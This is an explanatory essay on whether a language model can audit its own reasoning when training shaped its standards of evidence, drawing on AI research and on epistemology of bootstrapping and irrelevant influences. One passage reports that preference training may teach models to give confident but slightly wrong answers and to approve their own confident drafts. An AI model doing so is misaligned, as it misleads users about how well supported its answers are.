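# Can a trained system correct its own reasoning when training set its standards of evidence?

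## What self-audit is and what it has to check

Self-audit is a system's systematic check of its own conclusions, its reasoning or the standards behind them. People do it when they recheck a calculation or ask themselves why they believed a rumour. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can do it by drafting an answer, reviewing it and revising it. Any such review needs a standard of good evidence, and a language model gets that standard from training, which also shaped the answer under review. How much the review can check is therefore a question for both computer science and epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge and justified belief.

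Training supplies a set of evidential standards. These are rules or habits, stated or not, that determine what a reasoner counts as evidence and how much weight the reasoner gives it. One example is the rule that a large trial outweighs a small one. Another is a tendency to believe confident prose, even in a reasoner who would deny having it.

### Three faults in a medical answer

Suppose a doctor asks a language model whether a herbal extract prevents migraine, and gives it one published study of 24 patients who took the extract. The study had no comparison group, and the patients' attacks fell from six a month to four. The model answers that the extract works and halves the number of attacks. The doctor tells it to check that answer.

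The word "halves" is a slip, an error in applying a sound standard. The model was right to take the size of the effect from the reported figures, but it miscalculated, since a fall from six to four is a third. A second pass can catch this because applying the same standard correctly gives a different result.

Suppose the doctor also gives the model a notice from a national health agency, which found no benefit, and a dozen web pages that repeat the study's claim. Trusting official bodies would lead the model to reject the claim, but trusting whatever many sources repeat would lead it to accept the claim. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, found both habits in 13 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run). The models generally preferred government sources to newspapers and newspapers to private individuals, but repeating a claim from a less credible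 source could reverse the preference. A self-audit can detect that the two standards lead to opposite answers, but the model needs a further standard to choose between them, and it learned that one in training too.

The migraine answer has a worse problem, which is that the model treats a published positive result as enough to conclude that a treatment works. This standard is faulty because it leads to error even when the model applies it correctly. Migraine comes and goes, people tend to join a study when their attacks are at their worst, and many of the 24 patients might have improved without treatment. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether the treatment helped. The check confirms that a journal published the study and that the result was positive, changes "halves" to "reduces by a third", and accepts the conclusion. A more careful check would not catch the error, because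 it would apply the same faulty standard.

The faults can overlap. If the model has also learned from textbooks that studies without a comparison group prove little, its faulty standard conflicts with a better one, and the check can find that conflict. The check is harder when nothing else in the system contradicts the faulty standard, or when the faulty standard outweighs whatever does.

Researchers have observed something close to this example. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) gave 24 models the studies behind 100 reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that pools and grades medical evidence, and asked them 284 questions that the reviewers had already answered. The weaker the reviewers had rated the evidence, the less often the models agreed with them. DeepSeek V3, the best performer, matched the reviewers on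 92% of questions when every study pointed to their conclusion and on 41% when none did. The pattern persisted when a prompt told the models to describe each study's design and grade its evidence. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. Still, the experiment illustrates that a model told to judge quality has to use the standards it already has.

A model also cannot reliably report its standards of evidence. Schuster and colleagues also asked their models which of two sources was more credible. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the model rated one source more credible but had favored the other in its answers. An audit that starts from the model's list of its standards may therefore examine rules the model does not follow.

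Whether a conclusion is true is a separate question from whether it is well supported. The extract might in fact prevent migraine, in which case the faulty standard produced a true answer. Good reasoning can also produce a false one. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, separates the strength of medical evidence from truth using 395 "medical reversals", once-standard practices that a randomised trial later overturned. A doctor who followed one of them on the best evidence of the day reasoned well and was wrong. A self-assessment is a system's judgement of whether its own conclusion is correct or justified, and these are two different things to judge. Agolli (2026) stresses in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* that a self-assessment is also a judgement like any other, formed by some process from some information,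 and that it can be mistaken.

### How a language model acquires its standards

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers called weights, that turns a text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training adjusts the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides training into pretraining on a huge body of data and a later stage of refinement. Most of the model's standards of evidence arise as a by-product of training, and developers write down few of them.

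In pretraining, a model learns to predict billions or trillions of examples of text without being told which sources to trust. But some kinds of text agree with the rest of the data more often than others, and a model that picks up on the difference predicts better. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, isolated this effect in a small model. They gave famous people meaningless aliases and trained the model on "definitions" that linked an alias to a person. Each definition began with one of two random strings of characters, one used only for definitions that agreed with questions and answers elsewhere in the data, the other only for definitions that didn't. They then trained the model on new definitions, with no questions and answers to confirm or refute them. The model absorbed these more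 fully when they began with the string that had marked accurate definitions.

The difference was small, though it grew with the size of the model, and the set-up is artificial. The result is still instructive because the model acquired a standard of credibility while being trained only to predict the next token. That standard happened to be accurate, but the strings were arbitrary, and the experimenters could just as easily have trained the model to give more weight to the other one.

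In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on selected examples, often of the kind of answer they want, and the model learns to produce similar ones. If the example answers go quickly from a single study to a recommendation, the model may learn to do the same.

Reinforcement learning then replaces examples with grades. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the procedure used when the grades come from people. Labellers see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices and express them as a score. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly, with a penalty if it drifts too far from its earlier behaviour. The textbook warns that this procedure can amplify the labellers' biases, including a liking for long answers and flattery.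 *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that labellers often prefer a confident answer that is slightly wrong to a hedged one that is accurate, so the model learns to produce what looks like knowledge. If that is right, training has installed a faulty standard in the sense above, and a model reviewing its own draft may be inclined to approve it because it sounds confident.

Grades can also come from a program that compares a mathematical answer with the known result or runs the model's code. These grades don't depend on a labeller's taste, but they are limited to what such a program can check. No such program can check whether 24 patients are enough to justify advice on migraine.

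### Random and systematic error

A language model normally samples its answers. At each step, the software draws one token at random according to the probabilities the network computed, appends it to the text, and repeats. Two runs on the same prompt can therefore diverge at a single word and reach opposite conclusions.

This makes it possible to divide a model's error in two. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, borrow a formula from statistics:

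error = bias² + variance

A model's error has a systematic part, bias, which is a tendency towards one particular wrong answer, and a random part, variance, which is the scatter among its answers. Suppose we ask a model the same yes-or-no question 100 times, where the correct answer is yes, and score yes as 1 and no as 0. If it answers yes 70 times, its average is 0.7. Its bias is 0.3, so its squared bias is 0.09. Its variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the sum, 0.30, is its share of wrong answers. Most of this error is random, so asking again will often correct a wrong answer. If the model answers no all 100 times, its squared bias is 1 and its variance is 0, so asking again won't correct the error.

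Anyone can observe scatter by comparing the answers with one another, but measuring bias requires the correct answer because, as Hägele and colleagues note, bias exists only relative to a target.

A learned standard can be very consistent. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), people and language models rated the credibility of empty, spiritual-sounding statements attributed to either a scientist or a spiritual leader. People rated the scientist higher. The models favored the spiritual leader in ten of twelve combinations of model and question format, and in one format two models gave the scientist the lowest possible score on all 301 trials. Repeating the trials would not have revealed that this pattern was unusual. The comparison with human raters did, but it cannot show which side was right because the statements had no meaningful content.

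Slips correspond only roughly to random error, and faulty standards only roughly to systematic error. A model may misread the same awkward table every time, and it may apply a bad rule on some runs and forget it on others. Variation between answers is not always error, either. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) note that answers also vary when a question is ambiguous or when the model has no preference between the options. They wrote 175 questions meant to exclude both causes and sampled each model 20 times per question. Current models from OpenAI and Anthropic held on average the equivalent of 1.06 incompatible positions per question. This suggests that such models rarely contradict themselves on short, clear questions, and that the errors they do make there will mostly be repeated ones. Harder tasks may be different. Hägele and colleagues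 found that the random share of error rose as models reasoned for longer, though Graham and colleagues dispute their measure.

### Reliability and calibration

The reliability of a source is the proportion of its outputs that are correct over a stated range of questions. The range matters because a model can be reliable on arithmetic but unreliable on drug doses. Calibration is how well a source's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A forecaster is calibrated if about 70% of the claims it gives a probability of 70% turn out to be true, and likewise for other probabilities. If half the claims in a set are true, someone who answers "50%" to every one is perfectly calibrated, but their answers don't help anyone distinguish the true claims from the false ones. A useful forecaster must also discriminate, which means giving true claims higher probabilities than false ones.

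In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) found that models can rank hypotheses well but assign them poorly calibrated probabilities. They gave models a biological hypothesis and results from related experiments, then asked for the probability that a direct test would support the hypothesis. Given a random pair of one supported and one unsupported hypothesis, Claude Opus 5 ranked the supported one higher about 75% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol about 74%, both well above chance. But their probabilities were systematically too low, and neither model did significantly better than a forecaster who always says 50% on the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for supported, 0 for not).

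The same experiment turns an evidential standard into something measurable. The weight that a model gives to a piece of evidence is the change it causes in the log-odds of the hypothesis:

weight = log(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − log(p₀ / (1 − p₀))

where p₀ is the model's probability before it sees the evidence and p₁ the probability after. A move from 50% to 80% multiplies the odds by four. If hypotheses that receive such a push do not in fact have four times the odds of being true, the weight was wrong. Igoe and colleagues found that models overreacted, moving further than the outcomes justified. They could reduce the fault by training an open model on the Brier score. Rescaling the probabilities afterwards also improved calibration. Both remedies need the true outcomes, which a model reviewing its own work does not have.

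### Intrinsic and outside checks

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) coined the term "intrinsic self-correction" for the purest form of the practice, in which a model revises its own answer without help from tools, correct labels, humans or other models. Typically, the experimenter prompts the model to answer, review its answer, and answer again in light of the review. Experiments on how well this works have had mixed results. Huang and colleagues introduced the term because some earlier work had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, which keeps it from changing right answers to wrong ones. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) point out that improvement with outside help does not necessarily show that a model can recognise its own mistakes.

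An outside check is a test whose result does not depend on the judgement of the system being tested. For the migraine answer, a trial with a comparison group would be one. When a model writes both a program and its tests, running the tests is only partly an outside check, because the computer determines whether the program passes but the model chose what counts as passing. A second model judges separately, but it may have learned the same faulty standard from training on much the same text. A source's record of success is not an outside check if the source itself supplied the record. Epistemologists call relying on such a record bootstrapping.

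### The question

When a trained system audits itself, it has to use the evidential standards it acquired through training. The question is which errors in its conclusions, and which faults in the standards themselves, the audit can find and correct, and which it must miss however carefully the system carries it out.

People face this problem too. Children learn from parents and teachers whom to believe long before they can assess the advice, and an adult who later questions that upbringing does so with habits of thought it helped to form. Evolution raises the same difficulty, because natural selection favored accurate perception and memory only so far as accuracy helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. Nobody can examine the effects of upbringing and evolution without using a mind that both have shaped. Language models offer one practical advantage for research, because an experimenter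 can plant a standard on purpose, as Krasheninnikov and colleagues did with their random strings, and so know in advance what an audit should find.

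## A fuel gauge checked against its own readings

In 2000 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel published what has become the standard example of bootstrapping. A driver, Roxanne, believes whatever her car's fuel gauge shows. The gauge is in fact reliable, but she has never tested it and has no reason to think it either reliable or unreliable. In Barnett's version (*What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, 2013), she has no other way to find out how much fuel she has, because she cannot see into the tank or remember when she last filled it.

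On the first day Roxanne takes three steps:

1. She looks at the dashboard and believes that the gauge reads "full".
2. Because the gauge reads "full", she believes that the tank is full.
3. She puts the two beliefs together and concludes that the reading matches the contents of the tank.

The next day the gauge reads "¼", so she believes the tank is a quarter full and counts a second match. After ten days she has ten matches and infers that the gauge is reliable.

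Her conclusion is true, but she seems to have no more reason to believe it than she had on the first morning. Her record looks like the result of a test, but she filled in both columns from the same dial, so she would have counted ten matches even if the needle had been stuck at "full".

### Why reliabilism seems to approve every step

Vogel aimed the example at reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, says the theory is attractive partly because it connects justification with truth and has a short answer to scepticism. If our senses are reliable, the beliefs they give us are justified, even if we cannot prove to a sceptic that no demon is deceiving us. Vogel's example exploits the fact that, under reliabilism, the believer does not need to know that the process is reliable.

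Briesen, in *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity*, applies reliabilism to each step. Roxanne's eyesight is reliable, so she is justified in believing that the gauge reads "full". She forms her second belief by believing what the gauge shows, which is also a reliable process because the gauge works. The third belief follows from the first two by deduction. Reliabilists usually also accept that generalising from a long track record is a reliable process. It follows that Roxanne is justified in believing that her gauge is reliable.

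Most reliabilists add that a belief loses its justification if the believer has a defeater, such as a good reason to distrust the source. Roxanne has no such reason, and Titelbaum argues in *Tell Me You Love Me* that counting her mere lack of evidence as a defeater would go against the spirit of the theory. Titelbaum also shows that the problem arises even without generalising from many days. If Roxanne knows in advance that the gauge is either always right or always wrong, she can take the three steps on a single morning and deduce that it is always right.

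### Arguing in a circle

Richard Fumerton had already attacked reliabilism on these grounds in 1995. "You cannot use perception to justify the reliability of perception!" he wrote, in a passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, and he said the same of memory and induction. Reliabilism permits all three, which he took as a strong reason to reject it. The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid made the same complaint in the eighteenth century, when he compared using reason to defend reason with asking a man whether he is honest, a question that an honest man and a liar would both answer with yes.

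William Alston named this fault epistemic circularity and gave the most detailed account of it. He asked how anyone could show that sense perception is reliable. The simplest way is to collect a sample of perceptual beliefs and work out what proportion are true, but to check each belief we have to look, listen or touch again. If someone keeps asking what justifies the argument's premises, we eventually have to appeal to the reliability of perception. The argument is still not logically circular, because "perception is reliable" is not one of its premises. Alston held that the same problem arises for memory, introspection and reasoning.

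Yet Alston thought such arguments could still justify their conclusions. If perception really is reliable, and people can have justified perceptual beliefs without first establishing that it is, then the argument's premises are justified and can justify its conclusion. But he was troubled that anyone can use the same defence. A fortune-teller can claim that if the crystal ball is reliable, its record will show that it is. The argument therefore does not give us a way to separate sources that deserve trust from sources that do not. The same problem arises when a system uses its evidential standards to confirm those standards.

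### Cohen's argument and the problem of the criterion

Giving up reliabilism would not remove the difficulty. Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that it arises for every theory that allows basic knowledge, which is knowledge from a source that the knower does not yet know to be reliable. Anyone with such knowledge can use it to build a track record for the source. Altschul (2012), in *Entitlement, Justification, and the Bootstrapping Problem*, applies this to evidentialism, the theory that a belief is justified if the believer's evidence supports it. Many evidentialists hold that when a cube looks red to you, the experience alone justifies believing that it is red. You can then note that the cube is red and that your experience represented it as red, conclude that the experience was accurate, and repeat this with other objects until you seem to have shown that your eyesight is reliable.

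The obvious remedy is to forbid basic knowledge. Cohen states a principle, known as KR, that would do this. It holds that a source can give a person knowledge only if the person knows that the source is reliable. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, KR is too weak because it leaves open which knowledge has to come first. Coherentists, who hold that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together, can satisfy it. On their view, Roxanne could come to know the fuel level and the gauge's reliability at the same moment, once her beliefs fit together well enough. James Van Cleve objected that she could still take the same steps as before, with no extra work. To stop her, the principle has to require her to know that the gauge is reliable before she learns anything from it.

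This stricter requirement leads to the problem of the criterion, which goes back to the Pyrrhonian sceptics of antiquity. It arises from two claims that both look reasonable:

1. We can know that a belief from a source is true only if we first know that the source is reliable.
2. We can know that a source is reliable only if we first know that some beliefs from it are true.

Suppose Roxanne tries to satisfy the second claim by measuring the fuel with a dipstick. By the first claim, she must already know that the dipstick is reliable. To know that, she must have checked some of its readings by a third method, which also needs checking. She has a limited number of methods, so she must eventually return to one she has already used. If both claims are true, nobody can know anything. If we give up the first, Roxanne can use her easy proof again.

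Some philosophers have tried to give up the second claim. Reid thought that we know directly, by common sense, that our faculties are reliable. But common sense is then one more source, and we would have to rely on it to show that it is reliable. Crispin Wright proposed in 2004 that we are entitled to trust perception by default, without needing evidence that it is reliable, because inquiry would otherwise be impossible. Duncan Pritchard replied that this seems to show only that trusting our senses is practical, which a sceptic can accept.

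Even Wright's proposal does not help Roxanne, because it covers only fundamental processes such as perception, and she would still need evidence that her fuel gauge is reliable. In a trained system, the rule from the migraine example, that one published positive study is enough, resembles the gauge: the system can suspend the rule, test it by other means and continue reasoning. The problem of the criterion applies fully only to all the system's standards of inference taken together, because if the system suspended them all at once, it would have nothing left to test them with.

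### Three diagnoses

Nearly everyone agrees that Roxanne's procedure is bad, but far fewer agree on why. Titelbaum argues that it is bad because it could not have given her reason to think the gauge unreliable. He calls an investigation of a claim "no-lose" if the investigator starts with no justification for the claim, knows that the investigation will not give her justification for denying it, and knows that if the claim is true, she will end up justified in believing it. If reliabilism were true and Roxanne knew it, her ten days with the gauge would be a no-lose investigation.

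Titelbaum illustrates the absurdity with a king who wants to know whether a visiting jester, Giacomo, is a ladies' man. The king orders Giacomo to entertain the court with tales of his conquests, which must be true if he is a ladies' man and convincingly invented if he is not. Giacomo is in fact a ladies' man, so he tells the truth all evening. The king still has no more reason than before to believe that Giacomo is a ladies' man, since he ordered tales that would support that conclusion either way.

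Vogel had considered this diagnosis and doubted it. He observed that whatever process leads me to believe I am conscious could never lead me to believe I am not, yet it gives me knowledge. Titelbaum replies that the first condition excludes this case, because anyone able to investigate anything starts out with justification for believing that they are conscious. The reply seems right. It also shows that the fault lies in gaining support from a test that could not have failed, rather than in merely holding a belief that no test could overturn.

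In a related proposal, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology*, Jonathan Weisberg (2010) blames what he calls feedback. Roxanne infers facts about the tank from the readings, then uses those facts to support a conclusion about the gauge. If she had known independently that the tank was full whenever the gauge read "full", the gauge's reliability would have been probable, but the readings alone do not make it so. By treating her own inferences as new data, she gives the conclusion more support than the readings provide. Weisberg would ban all reasoning with this structure. Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, argue that a total ban is unwarranted and that milder restrictions are enough to block Roxanne's reasoning.

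A second diagnosis is that the premises depend on the conclusion. According to Wright, Roxanne cannot be justified in believing that the tank is full unless she is already justified in trusting the gauge, so her belief about the tank cannot supply that justification. Barnett defends a version of this view in which Roxanne's mistake comes at the beginning, when she relies on an untested gauge to form a belief about the fuel.

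He argues that it is hard to stop her at any later step. Suppose she is justified in believing that the tank is full. She can see that, given the reading, this means the gauge was right, so it would be strange for her to believe the tank is full but remain undecided about whether the gauge was right. If she is justified in believing that the gauge was right on all ten days, it would be just as strange for her to have no view on whether it is reliable. So if her belief that the gauge is reliable is unjustified, her belief about the fuel was unjustified too. On this account, consulting a questionable source about its own reliability is no worse than consulting it about anything else, because one should not yet rely on it at all.

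Altschul objects that this sort of requirement asks too much of ordinary believers. A young child who sees a red cube knows it is there, though she may be unable to think about whether her eyesight is reliable. Altschul says her belief has a more basic standing, which he calls entitlement, and he reserves the word "justification" for beliefs that a person infers from other beliefs and can give reasons for. He argues that being entitled to trust an experience does not entitle a person to conclude that the experience was accurate. That conclusion requires independent information, such as an optometrist's report.

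The third diagnosis, given by Peter Markie in *Easy knowledge* (2005) and by James Pryor, is milder, and holds that the fault in a circular argument is its failure to persuade. Alston's view suggests that such an argument may give a person real justification and still not convince anyone who doubts the conclusion, because they will also doubt the premises. Michael Bergmann extends the point to doubts about oneself. If I come to distrust my colour vision, I lose my justification for believing that the cube is red, and I cannot regain it with an argument that uses beliefs about colour.

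This diagnosis doesn't adequately explain Roxanne's case, because nobody, including Roxanne, doubts the gauge. She just doesn't know whether it is reliable, and her procedure still looks worthless. But the diagnosis does matter for self-audit. People usually ask for an audit because they doubt the system's conclusions, and even the most generous view of circular arguments implies that such arguments cannot settle that doubt.

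### What reliabilists reply

Reliabilists can deny that Roxanne's reasoning is acceptable under their theory. Briesen defends the reply that bootstrapping as a whole is an unreliable process. If 100 drivers followed Roxanne's procedure and half of them had broken gauges, all 100 would conclude that their gauges were reliable. Vogel had three objections to this reply.

Vogel first asked how a chain of reliable steps could be unreliable as a whole. Weisberg's account of feedback implies an answer, which is that generalising from cases is not reliable when the cases come from the source under test. Vogel also complained that any piece of reasoning belongs to many types, some reliable and some not, and that reliabilists have no principled way to pick the relevant one. Briesen agrees but points out that reliabilists face this problem everywhere. For example, someone who recognises a maple through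 a window is using good eyesight, which is reliable, but is also identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, which usually is not. A theory that can choose the right description there may be able to do so in Roxanne's case.

Vogel's remaining objection was that reliabilists need circular reasoning to answer scepticism. Briesen grants this only in part. Reliabilists can maintain without a circular argument that our beliefs about the world are justified, because our senses are reliable. They need a circular argument only to maintain that we are also justified in believing that those beliefs are justified. This concession does little damage to Briesen's defence of a theory of justification, but it matters when a system audits itself, because the audit is meant to establish whether the system's own beliefs are justified. Becker (2013), in *Why reliabilism does not permit easy knowledge*, argues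 instead that the whole problem depends on too crude an understanding of "reliable".

Other philosophers accept this circularity. Van Cleve argues that any theory strict enough to rule out bootstrapping leads to scepticism, and that bootstrapping is the lesser evil. *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* argues similarly that nobody can defend the reliability of memory without using memory, and that if this makes the defence worthless, no argument for the reliability of anything can succeed, even the argument that a car is reliable. But Altschul does not see why scepticism is any less tolerable if avoiding it means approving of reasoning like Roxanne's.

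Fumerton (2025) returned to the question in *Easy Knowledge Revisited*, three decades after he first addressed it. He now argues that we can get a satisfying answer only when justifying the belief that we are justified gives us no more assurance than we already had. On that view, Roxanne's ten-day record could be harmless, but it would not make the gauge any more trustworthy than it was on the first morning.

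The sceptical argument does show that circularity alone cannot be the fault. When Roxanne checks the gauge against a dipstick, she reads both with the same eyes and relies on her memory to compare them. This is still a real test, because she can see a mismatch. We can use probability theory to state how much such a test is worth.

### How much a match is worth

Suppose Roxanne begins with even odds, a probability of 0.5 that the gauge is reliable. After a match, Bayes' theorem gives

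P(reliable | match) = 0.5a / (0.5a + 0.5b) = a / (a + b)

where a is the probability of a match if the gauge is reliable and b the probability of a match if it is not. When Roxanne compares the gauge with a belief that she took from the gauge, a match is certain either way. Both a and b are 1, and the probability stays at 0.5 after one match or after a thousand.

Suppose she now checks the gauge against an independent dipstick, which matches a reliable gauge 95% of the time and an unreliable one 25% of the time, as it might if a broken needle pointed at random to one of four marks. One match raises the probability that the gauge is reliable to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.25), or 0.79. Each match multiplies the odds by 3.8, so three in a row raise the probability to 0.98. This assumes that each day's result is independent of the others, whether or not the gauge is reliable.

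She gains this support only because the test could have lowered the probability. Before she dips the stick, the chance of a mismatch is 40%, and a mismatch would reduce the probability to 0.06. The average of the probabilities after a match and after a mismatch, weighted by the chance of each result, is 0.5, which is where she began. This average equals the starting probability for any test, so a test that cannot lower the probability of a claim cannot raise it either. This is Titelbaum's objection to no-lose investigations in numerical form.

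The dipstick may be less independent than it looks. Suppose it is electronic and gets its reading from the gauge's own sensor on 80% of days, but measures the fuel as before on the rest. It then agrees with a reliable gauge 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 99% of the time and with an unreliable one 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 85% of the time.

| What Roxanne compares with the gauge | Match if reliable | Match if unreliable | After one match | After three matches | After one mismatch |
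|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her belief, taken from the gauge | 100% | 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 | cannot happen |
| An independent dipstick | 95% | 25% | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| A dipstick that copies the gauge on 80% of days | 99% | 85% | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.06 |

One match with the copying dipstick raises the probability only to 0.54, and Roxanne would need nine such matches to learn as much as she does from one match with the independent dipstick. A mismatch is as damaging as before, since it can happen only on a day when the dipstick actually measured the fuel, but the chance of one has fallen from 40% to 8%.

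A source can also fail its own test if its errors are erratic. Barnett describes a visitor, Raymond, to an island of knights, who answer every question correctly, knaves, who answer every question incorrectly, and fools, who answer at random. Raymond asks a stranger whether he is a knight, hears "yes" and believes him. This is not a no-lose investigation, because a fool could have answered "no". Only a fool could, so that answer would have shown Raymond that the stranger was not a knight. If Raymond began by thinking the three types equally likely, "yes" raises the probability of a knight from 0.33 to 0.40, which is some evidence but far too little for belief. If he asks five times and hears "yes" every time, he can practically rule out a fool, and the probability rises to 0.49. It can never pass 0.5, because a knave would have given the same answers as a knight.

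Repetition exposes the fool's random errors but not the knave's systematic ones. Alvin Goldman similarly argued in 1999 that if our vision were randomly unreliable, we would notice because it would give us masses of inconsistent beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the more realistic danger may be systematically unreliable vision, which we would go on trusting. A system that checks its learned standards only for consistency can likewise miss systematic errors.

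The formula requires Roxanne to know how often the dipstick copies the gauge, which she can't reliably infer from a run of matches. If she assumes the electronic dipstick is independent, she will calculate a probability of 0.98 after three matches, when the correct figure is 0.61. Three more matches would only make her more confident. To find the mistake, she would have to trace the wiring behind the dashboard. The same problem arises when several witnesses agree, or when a language model grades answers using the standards that produced them.

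## Philosophers who learn that their standards came from their graduate school

In 1961 G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate work in philosophy, because leaving Montreal for Europe seemed more exciting than leaving it for Massachusetts. At Oxford he learned to ask whether a claim was analytic, true purely because of what its words mean, or synthetic, true for some more substantial reason. "All bachelors are unmarried" is analytic if anything is, while "all bachelors are tetchy" is synthetic, because its truth would depend on what bachelors are like. In his second year he read an article by the Harvard philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine, who denied that there are any analytic truths. Cohen worked hard at Quine's arguments and decided that they were not good.

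He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Harvard mostly agreed with Quine. In *Paradoxes of Conviction*, a lecture he published in *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000), he says he could not believe this was an accident. Students at each school had heard the case for the local view from people they knew, which made it more persuasive. So in some sense he accepted the distinction because he had studied at Oxford, and having studied there is no reason to think the distinction is sound.

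Philosophers call a factor like where someone went to graduate school an irrelevant influence. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) defines the term as something that has influenced a person's belief but does not bear on whether the belief is true. A debunking argument uses such an influence to discredit the belief, as when someone says "you only think that because your parents did". Training can influence a language model in the same way when it rewards something other than accuracy.

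### Cohen's argument

Cohen was worried about beliefs that have survived reflection, like his own about Quine, rather than beliefs that people hold for no reason. He imagines identical twins who grow up apart, one a devout Presbyterian and the other a devout Catholic. When they meet, each has already heard the other's arguments and knows how to answer them. Then each realises that if they had swapped homes, she would almost certainly hold her sister's religion.

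Cohen turns the worry into an argument with three premises:

1. It is irrational to believe p rather than a rival claim q if you know that you lack good reason to prefer p.
2. You lack good reason to prefer p if you cannot justifiably believe that your grounds for p are better than another person's grounds for q.
3. Many people can come to see that they believe p rather than q because of their upbringing, and not because their grounds are better.

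It follows that these people's beliefs are irrational. The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which does not apply to everything we learn from our parents. Someone who believes the Earth is round might have believed it was flat if she had grown up among flat-earthers, but she can still say that her grounds are overwhelming. Cohen could not say the same of his grounds for accepting the distinction. Perhaps Oxford had given him a deeper case for it than Harvard students ever heard, but he was fairly sure that they had heard an equally deep case against it.

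Cohen found the argument's conclusion hard to accept, because it implied that a great many thoughtful people are irrational. He could not find the flaw, but he did not claim that the argument was sound. The blog post *Meta-Coherence vs. Humble Convictions* (2008) says that the story needs more detail. If Cohen considers the Harvard reasons impartially and thinks they are as strong as his own, that judgement should immediately undermine his belief. On this reading, the balance of reasons undermines his belief, and the two schools only draw his attention to it.

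White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, distinguishes what causes a belief from what grounds it. Remembering that a friend's baby is named Owen can both cause and ground the belief that the baby is a boy, whereas going to Oxford can only cause a belief. According to Vavova, White concludes that irrelevant influences are worrying only because they reveal disagreement. Vavova replies that the worry can remain when nobody disagrees. If a dictator has brainwashed the whole population, the lack of dissent does not make anyone's beliefs more trustworthy.

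### Breaking one's standards or acquiring different ones

Elga (2008) argues in *Lucky to be rational* that whether philosophers should lose confidence when they learn that their standards came from their graduate school depends on how the school influenced them. Suppose Harvard and Oxford teach the same standards of reasoning, but students at both schools violate them by trusting the local experts too much. Harvard students then accept arguments from Quine that are defective by their own standards, and Oxford students do the same with their teachers' arguments. A student who learns this should become less confident in the views those arguments support.

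Elga compares the student to a pilot who calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii, then notices that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia. Hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen, impairs judgement but can leave a pilot feeling relaxed and clear-headed. The pilot should now doubt her calculation, even if it is flawless, because she has evidence that she may have reasoned in a way she would herself reject.

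Now suppose that each school gives its students different fundamental standards, which they apply perfectly. Elga says that learning this should not reduce a student's confidence. The student may object that at least one school's standards must be wrong, that he had at least a 50% chance of acquiring wrong ones, and that he has no independent reason to think he was lucky. But his objection assumes that without an independent reason for confidence, he has no good reason for it. A sceptic could use the same assumption to cast doubt on everyone's standards, whatever their history, because some coherent standards are wrong and nobody has an independent reason to think that their own are not among them.

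Elga's two cases closely match a slip and a possibly faulty standard. If Elga is right, a system that learns about its training has reason to recheck how it applied its standards, but no new reason to doubt a standard it applies faithfully. In the migraine example, it would recheck the word "halves" but not the rule that one positive study is enough.

Elga defends this result with the story of Jill, whose parents tossed a coin when she was a baby and, because of how it landed, gave her a drug that makes arguments for God's existence seem more persuasive. They later show her a film of the coin toss and demonstrate the drug on other people. If it were never reasonable to stand by your judgements while believing that a coin toss had determined how you make them, Jill could never reasonably accept this evidence. That would be absurd, so it must sometimes be reasonable to say "I was lucky".

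Schechter replies in *Luck, Rationality, and Explanation* that a person's own standards may require them to lose confidence when they learn where those standards came from. We generally prefer theories that explain striking facts to theories that make them accidents, and a person's reliability about a whole subject is a striking fact. If their standards came from a coin toss, their reliability would be an accident, which is a reason to doubt that they are reliable.

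Schechter compares two believers. One thinks that God gave her the correct standards out of benevolence, and the other thinks that God chose hers by flipping coins. Neither has independent evidence that her standards are correct, yet the second has more reason to worry. Elga's account does not explain this difference. Schechter's does, because only the first believer can explain why her standards would be correct, though her explanation need not convince a sceptic.

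Schechter's reply seems the better guide to learned standards. The small model that Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained gave more weight to one string of characters because that string had marked accurate definitions, so the habit's origin explains why it was accurate. If a model gives more weight to confident prose because labellers enjoyed reading it, the habit's origin gives no reason to expect it to be accurate. A model that learns this has reason to doubt the habit, even if it has never broken its own rules.

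### When an influence is evidence of error

Vavova offers a way to separate harmless influences from harmful ones. Suppose you watch a short video in an experiment, read some data on pet therapy and become convinced that it works. The experimenters then tell you that half of the participants saw a video with hidden cues that primed them to find the data compelling. They cannot say which half you were in. You should lose confidence in your conclusion, even if you were unprimed and read the data correctly. The experimenters might also have been primed, but they have no evidence of it and need not worry.

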